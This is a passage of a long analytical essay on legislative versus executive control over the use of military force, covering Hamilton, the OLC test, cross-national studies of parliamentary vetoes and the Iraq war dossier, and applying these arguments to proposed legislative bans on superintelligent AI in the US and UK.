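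Voters appear to want something firmer than custom. Polling for the Liberal Democrats, who were promoting their own bill, found that 57 percent of Britons would support a compulsory parliamentary vote before any British military intervention in Iran and 24 percent would oppose it (Liberal Democrats' *Lib Dems demand mandatory vote in Parliament*).

Three prime ministers also wanted a law before they took office. Brown promised one in 2006, Cameron made similar promises the same year, and Starmer backed a "Prevention of Military Intervention Act" while in opposition. None of them passed one. Once in office, each came to value the power he had wanted to limit. A backbench bill would have to get past ministers, who control most of the Commons' time and, as in 1999, advise the Crown on whether to let the bill proceed.

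## The view that the executive should decide

In opposition, David Cameron and Keir Starmer both wanted a war powers law, and neither passed one as prime minister. Self-interest probably explains part of that. But many people who run governments, and the lawyers who advise them, also sincerely think one leader makes better decisions about using force than an assembly does.

Alexander Hamilton made the classic case in *The Federalist*, a series of essays from 1787–88 promoting the US Constitution. In No. 70 he argued for a single president instead of an executive council, because "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" come more easily to one person than to a group. In No. 74 he added that directing a war needs those qualities more than any other work of government. Later defenders of presidential power went further. Two weeks after the September 11 attacks, John Yoo, a lawyer in the Office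 of Legal Counsel, wrote that decisions about the military response "are for the President alone to make".

Hamilton claimed less than that. In Federalist No. 69 he assured readers that the president would only command the forces, whereas the British king could also declare war and raise armies, powers that the Constitution gave to Congress. He also thought that slowness did less harm in a legislature than in the executive, because disagreement encourages legislators to think before they act.

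### The executive's own test

The Office of Legal Counsel now makes a more modest claim than Yoo's, and administrations of both parties have relied on it. Under its two-part test, the president may use force without Congress if he reasonably concludes that:

- the operation will "serve sufficiently important national interests"; and
- its expected "nature, scope, and duration" fall short of a war that needs Congress's prior approval.

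The office uses "war" in this sense to mean "prolonged and substantial military engagements", usually ones that expose American forces to significant risk for a substantial period. Anderson notes that the executive has deliberately left this threshold vague. Its lawyers accept that the power exists only where Congress has not specifically restricted it, though they sometimes suggest that this limit does not apply in self-defense.

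The first half of the test excludes very little. For the 2018 strikes on Syria, the office cited regional stability, the humanitarian crisis and the need to deter chemical weapons, and a president could say something similar about most conflicts. The second half matters more, because in it the office concedes that the largest wars need a vote beforehand.

*War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict*, an article in a University of Chicago law journal, argues that the test was easy to pass while the United States fought much weaker enemies, but that even a limited strike on China or Russia could grow into a long and costly war. The president's own lawyers might therefore tell him to ask Congress in the conflicts where he most wants to act fast and threaten convincingly. The article predicts that those lawyers will be pressed to loosen the test, perhaps by relying on self-defense or on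 treaties with allies. It concludes that working with Congress, and possibly getting a statute in advance, would be safer legally and politically.

### Speed

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which is too little time for a legislature to meet and vote. Nobody seriously proposes requiring a vote in that case. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, Madison and Elbridge Gerry had "make war" changed to "declare war" so that the president could still repel sudden attacks. The German Act and the British Cabinet Manual have exceptions for emergencies. Even the joint resolution against the 2026 Iran war that senators brought out of committee in May would have let US forces defend themselves, collect intelligence and intercept Iranian retaliation against partner countries.

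Speed is a better argument when an ally needs help at once. In June 1950 North Korea invaded South Korea, and Harry Truman ordered the Navy and Air Force to give the South the fullest possible support. He didn't consult congressional leaders until the next day. His action was very popular, including in Congress, and his advisers considered asking for a resolution. They decided against it, partly because friendly congressional leaders feared that asking would weaken the president's claim that he didn't need one. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, instead sent Congress a list of 85 earlier military actions that presidents had taken on their own authority.

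The need for speed explains Truman's first order in Korea, but not why he kept fighting until he left office in January 1953 without asking Congress to authorize the war. Two years before the invasion of South Korea, the Justice Department had warned in a memorandum that sending troops to Palestine without a mandate from Congress, for more than protecting American lives and property, would go "considerably beyond existing precedents." Congress can be quick when it agrees with the president. It declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor and passed the 2001 AUMF three days after the September 11 attacks.

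When Cameron's government refused to legislate in 2016, the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, argued that even spelling out when ministers would consult MPs would reduce the armed forces' flexibility, and that ministers who then had to depart from the rule would be accused of bad faith. A detailed rule does carry that risk. Germany addresses it by letting ministers act first when they must and having judges check afterwards whether the urgency was real.

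### Secrecy

A public debate can warn the enemy and expose spies or intelligence that an ally shared in confidence. Theresa May gave this reason, along with the need for speed, when she defended the 2018 strikes on Syria.

Legislatures already have ways to hear secrets. US law requires the president to report covert operations to the intelligence committees, and in extraordinary circumstances he may tell only eight members: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior members of the two committees. The House of Commons held secret sessions during both world wars. A legislature can also approve an operation without knowing when or where it will begin, and the Bundestag leaves those decisions to commanders.

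These arrangements prevent leaks better than they provide consent, because the eight members cannot discuss what they have heard with colleagues and a briefing gives them no power to refuse. The Commission led by Volker Rühe also accepted that secret special forces missions would continue without an ordinary prior vote. Secrecy therefore justifies an exception for small, brief operations, but it is a much weaker reason for one in a large war, since the enemy can usually see the troops assembling.

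### Credible threats

Presidents threaten force far more often than they use it, and a threat works only if the other side believes it. Defenders of executive power argue that an adversary will discount a threat that a legislature may block, because the adversary can wait for the vote or lobby to influence it. The article on major power conflict, drawing on Columbia law professor Matthew Waxman, explains that credibility depends on legal authority as well as military strength, because an adversary will consider whether the leader is allowed to carry out the threat. This gives executive lawyers a reason to claim broad powers even when no president plans to use them. Such claims also carry little legal risk, since courts won't normally rule on one until someone acts on it.

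But Waxman also argues that legislative backing can strengthen a threat. According to the political scientist Kenneth Schultz, an opposition party has good reason to expose a bluff because it gains when the government is embarrassed, so a foreign leader who sees the opposition support a threat can infer that the threat is serious. Dwight Eisenhower seems to have understood this. In January 1955, when China was shelling islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, he asked Congress to authorize him in advance to defend Taiwan. He believed he already had some of the authority, but he wanted Beijing to see that the country was behind him. Congress agreed almost unanimously.

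Requiring a president to ask legislators first probably makes bluffing harder, but it should not weaken a threat that most of them support. In 2013 Barack Obama's threat against Syria depended on a vote that he would probably have lost, and a president who could strike alone would have looked more dangerous. Even so, Bashar al-Assad agreed to give up his chemical weapons before either chamber voted. The case is weak evidence either way, because he may have feared that Obama would strike anyway, or Russia may have wanted the deal for its own reasons.

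### Elections afterwards

Hamilton also argued in No. 70 that a single executive is easier to hold responsible, because members of a council can blame one another when things go wrong. On this view, a vote beforehand spreads the blame, because legislators who approved a war find it awkward to criticize it and the president can reply that they agreed. Those who hold this view would rather let the president decide and let voters judge the result. May took the same view of the 2018 strikes.

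The argument has some force, since Tony Blair did share responsibility for Iraq with the MPs who voted for it. But an American president in his second term cannot run again, so voters can punish only his party. They did so in November 2026, and the war in Iran did not stop. Voters also have to choose on many issues at once. The main reason for wanting a vote first is that replacing a leader does not undo what he did.

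### Trump, Burnham and the superintelligence bans

Donald Trump applied the executive view to AI in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, the day before Bernie Sanders introduced his ban. He said of superintelligence that "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Common Dreams, and that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He also announced that American documents would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so he was probably promising to encourage AI in general and may not have meant systems that exceed human ability. But he named no point at which his government would stop a developer.

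Trump's most direct statement about who should decide came in a September social media post, in which he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Associated Press, 2026). A president would need good information to fill that role, yet the American center that evaluates AI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. According to The Standard, Trump has also ruled out mandatory licensing of new models before release, in an executive order that includes some measures on national security risks.

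Presidents claim that they may take military action without Congress, but on AI Trump says in effect that private companies may act without asking either Congress or him. He has left himself some room to change course, since Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* reports that he earlier mentioned monitoring the technology through the Justice Department if necessary.

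Trump's main reason is China. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" he wrote the day before the speech, adding that the United States was ahead and he would keep it there. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reports that he also compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change. Neither the United States nor China had joined the more than 20 countries whose leaders were calling for binding safety measures.

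Competition is a serious objection to a ban that binds only one country, because Chinese developers could carry on. Supporters of a ban have two replies. PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* argues that governments must prepare for the possibility that even the creators of these systems cannot reliably control them. If they cannot, the winner of the race might not have a weapon it could use. The Sanders bill would also direct the government to seek international agreement on AI safety standards, according to the Hong Kong outlet HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI*. But neither reply helps much if China refuses to agree and its developers manage to keep control of their systems. Then competition could be a good reason for Congress to vote for development. It is a weaker reason to keep the question from Congress, whose members already weigh the threat from China when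 they vote on defense budgets.

The British government shares the worry about other countries but draws a milder conclusion. Figueiredo reports that it called the Sobel bill not the "right approach", and no fuller public explanation has come to light. Its answers to related proposals suggest why. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, wanted ministers to have a legal power to order the emergency shutdown of an AI model. A government spokesperson replied that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere", according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was not responding to the bill when he told Times Radio that he was "incredibly worried" about human extinction, but that Britain would reduce the risks in the long term only by building the technology itself, "shaped by our values"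 (Lynch, in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*).

The first of these reasons does not fully answer Sobel, because his supporters want other countries to act too. Their letter to Andy Burnham asked him to use Britain's G20 presidency to build a "coalition of the willing" against the threat (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Burnham has since taken up part of that request. On 30 November he told senior MPs that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety through the G20, and he announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. His proposals so far give Parliament no vote on whether anyone may build a superintelligence.

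### A programme that takes months

Hamilton was thinking of battles, but companies take months to train a leading AI model, after spending longer raising money and building data centers. The Bundestag usually decides on a military deployment within two sitting weeks, so a legislature would have time to vote before a training run began and again before the model was released.

Speed matters far more once a dangerous system is running and has to be shut down. Clement-Jones proposed a power to shut down such systems. A government that wanted the executive to be able to act quickly had a strong reason to accept it, but Burnham's government turned it down.

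The secrecy argument applies only partly to AI. Companies have secrets, and a public vote should not reveal how to build or steal a dangerous system. But the argument assumes that the executive knows more than the legislature, which may not be true of AI. In September the Financial Times reported that the developer Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British government's testing institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The institute's most important warning so far was not kept secret. It wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and he read parts of the letter to MPs the next day and promised to publish it that afternoon.

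Credibility serves a different purpose with superintelligence, because governments would be trying to convince rivals that they will hold back. A president could offer China a mutual pause and reverse it the next day, but a statutory ban would be harder to drop. Elections are the weakest safeguard when an act may be irreversible, and the heads of AI companies are not elected. The Democrats' victory in November has revived interest in the Sanders bill, but Trump can veto it until his term ends in January 2029.

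Supporters of executive control have a stronger argument in the pace of AI development, which may now be too fast for legislatures. The institute's letter, which Byrne (2026) reproduces in part in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, says that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. But it calls the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "highly uncertain". Ben Lake, a Welsh MP who led a Commons debate on 19 November, argued that regulation had fallen behind more powerful systems, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. Britain still has no comprehensive AI law, although lawyers expected a government bill in 2024, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

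Slow legislatures are a problem for anyone who wants a ban soon. Once the law requires prior approval, however, legislative delay holds up the developer, who may not proceed until members vote. A legislature can also leave the fastest-changing details to officials, as the Sanders bill does with its computing threshold.

The executive has not been much quicker either. In December 2025 the British technology department insisted that existing rules could keep pace with AI, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Less than a year later, 10 Downing Street reported the prime minister's warning that AI was advancing "much faster than anyone expected". The summit at which Burnham hopes to agree his compact is on 27 and 28 November 2027, a year after the institute's letter, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

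## Whether a legislature's veto changes what governments do

Supporters and opponents of requiring a vote before war usually both assume that the vote would change what the government does. Political scientists have tested this by comparing countries whose parliaments can veto military deployments with countries whose parliaments cannot, and by studying how party control of Congress affects American presidents. A few have also run experiments on voters. The historical record is hard to interpret because a government that expects to lose a vote usually avoids holding one.

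### Requests that governments never make

The simplest measure of a veto is how often parliaments use it. *Parliaments in security policy* (Mello and Peters, 2018), a review of the research, reported that open vetoes are extremely rare, especially in parliamentary systems. It did not conclude that parliaments are powerless, since members can also influence decisions through questions, hearings and private bargaining. A prime minister who expects to lose a vote may also drop the plan, change it, or find a version that needs no vote, none of which would appear in the voting record.

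Suppose three countries each bar their governments from sending troops abroad without parliament's approval. Over ten years, each parliament receives 12 requests and approves them all.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deployments the government wants | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Deployments a majority would approve | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Requests | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Approvals | 12 | 12 | 12 |
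| Deployments without a request | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total deployments | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| Deployments the veto prevented | 8 | 0 | 0 |

A parliament's record of approving every deployment it votes on doesn't show whether its veto changes what the government does. Three hypothetical countries could all have that record. In country A, ministers drop eight plans because they know parliament would reject them. In country B, members approve whatever ministers propose, so the veto has no effect. In country C, ministers want as many deployments as in A, but they carry out the eight unpopular ones under a label that needs no vote, such as "training" or "defensive".

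Counting deployments as well as votes would distinguish country C from the other two but not A from B, because A and B both send troops 12 times. To tell A from B, a researcher would have to know how many deployments each government wanted, and governments seldom publish the plans they abandon.

The same problem limits what anyone can infer from the Bundestag, which approved all 138 requests it received up to 2015. If each request had carried an independent 2 percent chance of defeat, the probability of at least one defeat would have been about 94 percent. So German ministers probably faced very little risk when they did ask, although many requests renewed existing missions and were not really independent. The 138 approvals don't show how members would have voted on the plans that ministers dropped.

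Government defeats are also hard to interpret, because they mostly happen when a leader miscounts the votes, as David Cameron did over Syria in 2013. A parliament that often defeats its government may be strong, or its ministers may be bad at predicting votes.

A ban on superintelligence would leave an equally ambiguous record. If no developer ever asked Congress to lift it, the ban might have deterred them all, or some might be building such a system under a description that the ban didn't cover.

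More data on votes does not solve the problem. *Introducing the parliamentary deployment votes database* (Ostermann and Wagner, 2024) describes 1,022 votes on military missions, held in 21 countries between 1990 and 2019, with the positions of 301 parties. *Parliamentary Deployment Votes Database version 3* (July 2021) contains 5,540 individual party votes. The database is a good source on which parties support military missions, but it includes a mission only if there was a vote on it.

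Canadian governments may deploy troops without asking the House of Commons, so researchers can compare the deployments that ministers put to a vote with those they did not. *Parliamentarizing war* (Lagassé and Massie, 2023) examined 59 deployments between 1950 and 2019 and found that only 15 went to a vote. It tested four possible reasons for holding a vote using the phi coefficient, which measures how closely two yes-or-no facts are associated. Votes were more likely when the Conservatives or their predecessors were in power and when the mission involved combat or a risk of it. A wish to share the blame seemed to matter less.

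Whether the government had a majority made almost no difference. Minority governments are the most likely to lose a vote, which gives them more reason to avoid one, but they also have more reason to get other parties' agreement in advance, because those parties can bring them down. The two motives may cancel out. With only 15 votes to study, either would be hard to detect.

### Twenty-five governments and one war

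The 2003 invasion of Iraq avoids part of this difficulty because every European government had to decide at the same time whether to join the same war, so researchers do not have to guess how many opportunities to go to war each one had. Dieterich, Hummel and Marschall, in *»Kriegsspielverderber«?* (2009, roughly "spoilsports of war"), compared the 25 democracies that were European Union members at the time (15) or about to join (ten).

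The study uses the 2003 Iraq War because public opinion was similar in all the countries it covers. In a Gallup survey of January 2003, at least 60 percent of respondents in each country, and more than 80 percent in most, opposed taking part without a UN mandate. If parliaments pass on what voters want, the countries with strong parliaments should have stayed out. Governments with weak parliaments were free to join or stay out, and France's stayed out.

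To classify the parliaments, Dieterich and colleagues read constitutions, statutes and rules of procedure, sent a questionnaire to all 25 and followed up by telephone. They rated each country's part in the war on a five-level scale, from ground combat troops down to no help. Six countries sent forces of some kind.

| Parliament's power over deployments | Countries | Sent forces to the war |
| --- | --- | --- |
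| Must approve every deployment in advance | 11 | Lithuania |
| Must approve in advance, with exceptions | 4 | Denmark |
| Can reverse a deployment afterwards | 2 | Czech Republic |
| Must receive information only | 4 | Poland, Spain |
| No specific powers | 4 | United Kingdom |

Three of the 17 countries whose parliaments had some form of veto sent forces, as did three of the eight whose parliaments had none. The odds of sending forces were therefore 2.8 times as high without a veto (3 to 5, compared with 3 to 14). Across all five levels of power and participation, countries with stronger parliaments tended to participate less, as expected. The correlation was moderate, at −0.376 on Kendall's tau-b, which runs from −1 to 1.

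The comparison is also fragile. If the six countries that sent forces had been drawn at random from the 25, three or more would have come from the weak-parliament group about 27 percent of the time. The result also depends on how Britain is classified. Dieterich and colleagues put it among the weak parliaments because ministers had no legal duty to seek Parliament's approval, but Tony Blair did seek it, and a defeat would probably have kept British troops out. Counting Britain as a country whose parliament had a veto lowers the ratio from 2.8 to 1.4.

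Part of the correlation comes from the five countries that gave no help. All five had strong parliaments, but four of them, Austria, Finland, Malta and Sweden, were also outside NATO. Dieterich and colleagues did not think NATO membership explained the pattern, because members differed a good deal in what they did.

Another 14 countries sent no forces but let the coalition use bases, ports or airspace. Germany, France and Belgium were among them, although all three governments criticized the war. A veto over troops evidently did not prevent other kinds of help. British MPs faced the same gap in 2026, when Keir Starmer opened British bases to American bombers.

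The study also stops in April 2003. Italy and the Netherlands, whose parliaments had a veto, stayed out of the invasion but sent troops to help occupy Iraq that summer. The veto may have delayed them, or their governments may have found an occupation easier to justify than an invasion.

Dieterich and colleagues warned that 25 cases are too few to rule out other explanations, and that a correlation does not show that any parliament restrained its government. To show that, someone would have to trace how each country made its decisions.

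### Five missions instead of one

Wagner (2018), in *Is there a parliamentary peace?*, repeated the test on more wars. He asked whether NATO members and countries in its Partnership for Peace program were less likely to join a military intervention if their parliaments had a veto. He covered five operations, from the Kosovo war of 1999 to the campaign against the Islamic State, with 25 to 35 countries in each.

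Mello and Peters report that the results modestly supported the idea that a veto reduces participation. Countries with weak parliaments were more likely to join some of the operations, but a veto made no such difference in the American-led war in Afghanistan after September 11 or in the war in Iraq.

Two studies of the Iraq war disagree, even though one of them chose that war as the case most likely to show an effect. The difference in their samples explains some of the disagreement. Bulgaria is in Wagner's group of countries but not among the earlier study's 25. Mello and Peters list it with Denmark and the Baltic states as places where parliament had a veto and the public opposed the war, but parliament authorized military participation anyway. The earlier study, which covers only January to April 2003, classifies Estonia and Latvia as giving only logistical help.

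Wagner's explanation is that governments treated the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq as tests of loyalty to the United States. A member of parliament who doubts a war may still vote for it if rejecting it could lose the country American protection. This explanation fits the countries that had just joined NATO or were about to, as well as Gerhard Schröder's 2001 confidence vote on Afghanistan. An appeal to beat a foreign rival to superintelligence might weaken a legislature's veto in a similar way.

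Tim Haesebrouck's research on the campaign against the Islamic State suggests a more lasting role for the veto. He found that the absence of parliamentary war powers was among the conditions that led countries to take part. But Mello and Peters, who review his work, conclude that a parliament's legal powers explain little unless researchers also consider public opinion and which parties hold the seats.

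### Which countries have a veto in the first place

Countries did not receive their war powers at random, which is a problem for all these comparisons. *External Threat and Democratic Institutions* (Peters and Wagner, 2010) records whether parliament had to approve military missions in advance in 49 established democracies from 1989 to 2004. Of the 616 country-years (one country in one year) in the data, parliament had a veto in 209 and none in 356, and the rules were unclear in 51.

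Safer countries were more likely to have a veto. In 1999, countries without one spent an average of 2.7 percent of GDP on defense, compared with 1.6 percent for countries with one. Countries without a veto had also been involved in more armed disputes with other states. Both gaps remained when Peters and Wagner left out the extreme cases, Israel for spending and the United States for disputes. In the years they report, each additional percentage point of GDP spent on defense was associated with 70 to 87 percent lower odds of having a veto.

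They also found that legislatures seldom had a veto in countries with a British constitutional tradition, presumably because those countries had inherited the royal prerogative. In 1999, 43 percent of the countries without a veto belonged to the Commonwealth, compared with 7 percent of those with one. Neither a bloody past defeat nor a recent transition to democracy made a clear difference, although few countries were in transition.

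Feeling safe may lead a country both to avoid wars and to accept a slow procedure for entering them. If so, giving a veto to the parliament of a more threatened country would change less than the comparisons suggest. Mello and Peters add that veto rights often exist alongside constitutional limits on the use of force and a political culture wary of it. Germany has all three, so we cannot credit its caution to the Bundestag's vote alone.

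Countries also drop vetoes when they become inconvenient. Of the five countries whose rules changed substantially, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia all dropped their vetoes after 2000, and only Cyprus adopted one, in 2003. Case studies suggest that the four dropped theirs because they were joining NATO and its rapid reaction forces. This may mean that a veto lasts longest where it constrains the government least. Germany's parliamentary reservation is a partial exception, since it survived similar pressure from the country's allies.

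### Congress without a veto

American presidents have for decades used military force without Congress's prior approval. A comparison within the United States can therefore show whether a legislature affects decisions it has no practical way to forbid, but it cannot measure the effect of requiring prior approval.

Mello and Peters summarize research by William Howell and Jon Pevehouse showing that how often presidents send troops abroad depends partly on whether their own party controls Congress. Presidents know that a hostile majority can hold hearings, attack the policy in public and make funding harder to get, even if it never passes a binding law. If this deters a president, the effect shows up only in operations that he did not start.

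A president's popularity might also explain Howell and Pevehouse's finding. Voters tend to elect a president's party to Congress when they like him, and a popular president may feel freer to use force whatever its members think. Donald Trump began the Iran war while Republicans controlled both chambers, which fits both explanations. From January he will face Democratic majorities in both chambers. On Howell and Pevehouse's account he should then start fewer new operations, but they studied decisions to begin using force, and a president already at war has different reasons to continue.

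The effect of the War Powers Resolution itself is harder to isolate. *Ballotbox Diplomacy* (Auerswald and Cowhey 1997) studied its relation to the use of force. Even a sharp fall in the length of American operations after the Resolution passed in 1973 would not prove that the statute was responsible, because the United States also withdrew its last combat troops from Vietnam and ended conscription that year. After Vietnam, presidents had good reasons to prefer short operations with or without a 60-day clock.

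### What voters do

Experiments avoid the problem of missing requests because the researcher decides what happens. In a survey experiment, the researcher randomly assigns respondents to read different versions of a story. If the groups answer differently, the difference almost certainly comes from the text.

Douglas Kriner used this method to test whether members of Congress can restrain a president who has bypassed them. As Mello and Peters describe, he found that members' statements changed people's views on using force in particular cases. He argues that legislators with weak legal powers can still make a war more politically damaging by speaking against it.

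It is less clear whether voters punish a leader simply for skipping the vote. The political scientists Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski have found in experiments that Americans rate a president lower when he gets a policy by acting alone than when he gets the same policy through Congress. Dino Christenson and Kriner argue instead that most people judge a president's unilateral acts by party loyalty and by whether they like the policy. If they are right, a leader who bypasses the legislature to do something popular has little to fear, and James Strong's early case for the British convention, which relied on the political damage a leader would suffer for ignoring MPs, applies mainly to unpopular wars.

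Experiments also have a weakness, because respondents answer minutes after reading a paragraph, while voters judge a war years later, along with prices, jobs and the candidates. Republicans probably lost both chambers because of the Iran war, but nobody can tell from the result how many voters objected to the lack of congressional authorization and how many objected only to the war itself.

### Effects short of a refusal

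A required vote can also change a deployment without preventing it. *Peaceful legislatures?*, a comparison of Germany and Italy since the Cold War, argues that parliaments influence how forces are used on a mission as well as whether they go. A government that needs votes may accept a smaller area, a shorter period or tighter rules on when soldiers may shoot. In the invented example, such a request would count as another easy win for the government, even though ministers had already weakened its terms.

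Legislators may also approve a mission in exchange for concessions unrelated to it. In a study of Denmark, the Netherlands and Israel that Mello and Peters review, Sibel Oktay found that coalition governments often want the opposition's support for security decisions and make concessions in other policy areas to get it. The opposition gains from such a bargain, but the military operation may go ahead unchanged.

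Votes can even make a mission easier to continue. In *The unintended consequences of parliamentary involvement*, Lagassé and Mello compared how Canada and Germany voted on the war in Afghanistan. The government needed parliament's approval in Germany but not in Canada. They found that voting reduced democratic debate in both countries and made policy less responsive to the public. Party leaders had reasons to cooperate to secure large majorities, especially once troops were abroad, and parties that had voted for the mission were in a weak position to criticize it. Lagassé and Massie similarly suggest that governments hold optional votes partly because approval helps them use force.

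Defenders of executive power also complain that a prior vote spreads the blame. But it can do so only if members consent, and the evidence for these effects comes from legislatures that mostly supported the mission from the start.

### Where the three kinds of study agree

Comparisons between countries, research on Congress and survey experiments all suggest that legislators' willingness to oppose the executive matters at least as much as their legal power to do so. Denmark's parliament had a veto but approved the deployment to Iraq despite public opposition to the war. The House of Commons had no legal veto in 2013 but prevented British strikes on Syria. Members of Congress seem to influence presidents mainly by threatening to create political problems for them, which requires members who are willing to do so.

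The studies also agree that much of a legislature's influence comes before or outside a vote, through what leaders expect members to do and what members tell the public. A low number of refusals is therefore weak evidence for or against a veto's effect. Supporters of the German system who point to missions that ministers never proposed need examples from the government's files as well as the theory.

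It is unclear how much a legal veto adds once a majority already opposes the executive. Wagner's results suggest that it adds something in ordinary missions but very little when an ally demands loyalty. The Iran war gives one reason to expect a larger effect than cross-country statistics can detect. The majorities that Trump ignored in June 2026 could have withheld approval beforehand if the law had required it. But he might still have won a vote in February, before the war began, because his party held both chambers and the war was not yet unpopular with its members.

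## Votes taken on wrong information or in open-ended terms

If Trump had asked Congress for authority to attack Iran in February 2026 and won the vote, the war would have had formal consent, but the value of that consent would have depended on what members knew and how much they had agreed to. Legislators have approved wars on wrong evidence, and in terms so loose that presidents relied on the same vote decades later against enemies nobody had in mind. An executive can therefore satisfy a rule requiring prior approval without getting meaningful consent.

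### The dossier on Iraq's weapons

Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons on 24 September 2002, the day MPs returned for the emergency debate he had reluctantly granted. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), an official investigation under Sir John Chilcot, found that ministers had designed the dossier to win parliamentary and public support for urgent action to disarm Iraq. Ministers wanted readers to take its judgments as those of the Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior officials who assess intelligence for ministers, to give it more authority.

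Blair wrote in the foreword that, in his view, the intelligence had put two things "beyond doubt": that Saddam Hussein had gone on making chemical and biological weapons, and that he was still trying to develop nuclear ones. The committee's claims were weaker. It judged that Iraq had continued to produce chemical and biological agents, the substances that go into such weapons. It also listed covert attempts to buy nuclear technology, but the dossier made clear that Iraq could not build a nuclear weapon while sanctions remained effective. MPs could have seen the difference by comparing the foreword with the main text, though the Inquiry thought Parliament was unlikely to have given the two different weight.

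Experts on the Defence Intelligence Staff questioned how certain some of the judgments sounded. Brian Jones, who ran its branch on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, put his reservations in writing on 19 September, the day the committee met to agree the text. The Inquiry found no evidence that the committee's other members knew about these reservations.

Chilcot's team did not question that Blair believed what he wrote, and it found no evidence that his office had improperly influenced the text. The failure seems to have been that the claims became firmer as they passed from analysts to the committee, then to the prime minister and MPs, and nobody along the way had much reason to weaken them.

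The committee also never formally reassessed its judgments after 9 September, although MPs did not vote on the war until the following March. By then UN inspectors were back in Iraq, and their chief, Hans Blix, had told the Security Council on 7 March that Iraq was no longer preventing them from working. The Inquiry thought this report should certainly have prompted a review. Officials took Iraq's denials as further evidence of deceit, and neither the committee nor the policy makers it advised ever examined the possibility that Iraq had no such weapons. In September 2004 the Secret Intelligence Service withdrew a significant part of the intelligence behind the dossier.

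Lord Butler, a former cabinet secretary, had already reviewed the weapons intelligence for the government. He concluded in July 2004 that ministers and officials had relied on it more heavily than was justified.

MPs had a source of information besides the government, because Blix reported in public. France, Germany and Russia drew on the same inspections when they argued for giving the inspectors more time, and many MPs voted against the war. MPs who supported the war could have given the inspectors more weight, but they would have had to trust a UN official over their own prime minister and intelligence agencies.

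### The Attorney General's two answers

MPs also knew little about the government's legal advice. In November 2002, Security Council resolution 1441 had given Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. Lord Goldsmith, the Attorney General and the government's chief legal adviser, had to decide whether Iraq's failure to comply would revive the Council's 1990 permission to use force or the Council would have to pass a second resolution.

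When the government formally requested advice from Lord Goldsmith, the Attorney General, in December 2002, it told him not to respond immediately. Until 7 March 2003, Blair and his chief of staff asked him not to share his views with other ministers without their agreement. His written advice of 7 March set out both readings of Resolution 1441. He thought a second resolution was the safest course. He also thought there was a "reasonable case" for going without one, but he was not confident that a court would accept it. He wrote that the argument would hold only if the government had hard evidence that Iraq had failed to cooperate, and that the inspectors' views on that would be highly significant.

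The armed forces and the civil service wanted a clearer answer, and on 13 March Goldsmith concluded that the "better view" was that war would be lawful without a second resolution. The next day his office asked Blair's to confirm that Iraq had committed further breaches, which was essential to the legal basis. Blair's private secretary confirmed on 15 March that this was the prime minister's "unequivocal view". The Inquiry could not establish what specific grounds Blair had for this view, and found that he had neither requested nor received considered advice on the evidence.

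On 17 March Goldsmith gave Parliament a short written answer that set out the legal basis for war, and the Cabinet received the same text. It left out the opposing arguments from his advice ten days earlier and did not explain how the government had concluded that Iraq had missed its final opportunity. MPs voted the next day. The legal conclusion they had been given depended on Iraq having missed that opportunity, and the government's basis for saying it had was the belief of Tony Blair, who was asking for their votes.

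The Inquiry concluded that the Cabinet had not been misled, but that ministers should have known about the legal uncertainty before making so grave a decision. Scottish Legal News' *Iraq Inquiry* reported that Chilcot called the way the government had settled the legal basis "far from satisfactory" but took no position on whether the war was legal. Butler's remit covered only the weapons intelligence, but his report also discussed the legal advice to some extent, as Littman notes in *Iraq*, a lawyer's commentary on the report. Littman found Goldsmith's conclusion surprising.

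The Iraq Inquiry accepted that a no vote in the House of Commons on 18 March 2003 could still have kept Britain out of the invasion, so better information might have changed what the country did.

In the Syria debate of 2013, MPs distrusted a better case for military action because of the case made for the Iraq war ten years earlier. David Cameron told the House that nobody could be completely certain who had carried out the chemical attack near Damascus, which was much more candid than Blair's foreword. But his government again gave MPs its legal conclusion without the full advice. UN inspectors soon confirmed that someone had used sarin in the attack.

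### Congress decides early

The US Congress voted on Iraq in October 2002, before UN weapons inspectors returned and five months before the invasion. Its resolution let George W. Bush use force "as he determines to be necessary and appropriate" to defend the country against Iraq and enforce UN resolutions. He only had to report to congressional leaders that he had found diplomacy insufficient. The Senate approved the resolution by 77 votes to 23.

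Shortly before the vote, the intelligence agencies sent Congress a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programs, more than 90 pages long. Press reports later suggested that only a handful of senators had read beyond the summary. Reading the whole estimate would have shown senators more fully where the agencies disagreed, but it would not have revealed the truth. An American commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments on Iraq's weapons.

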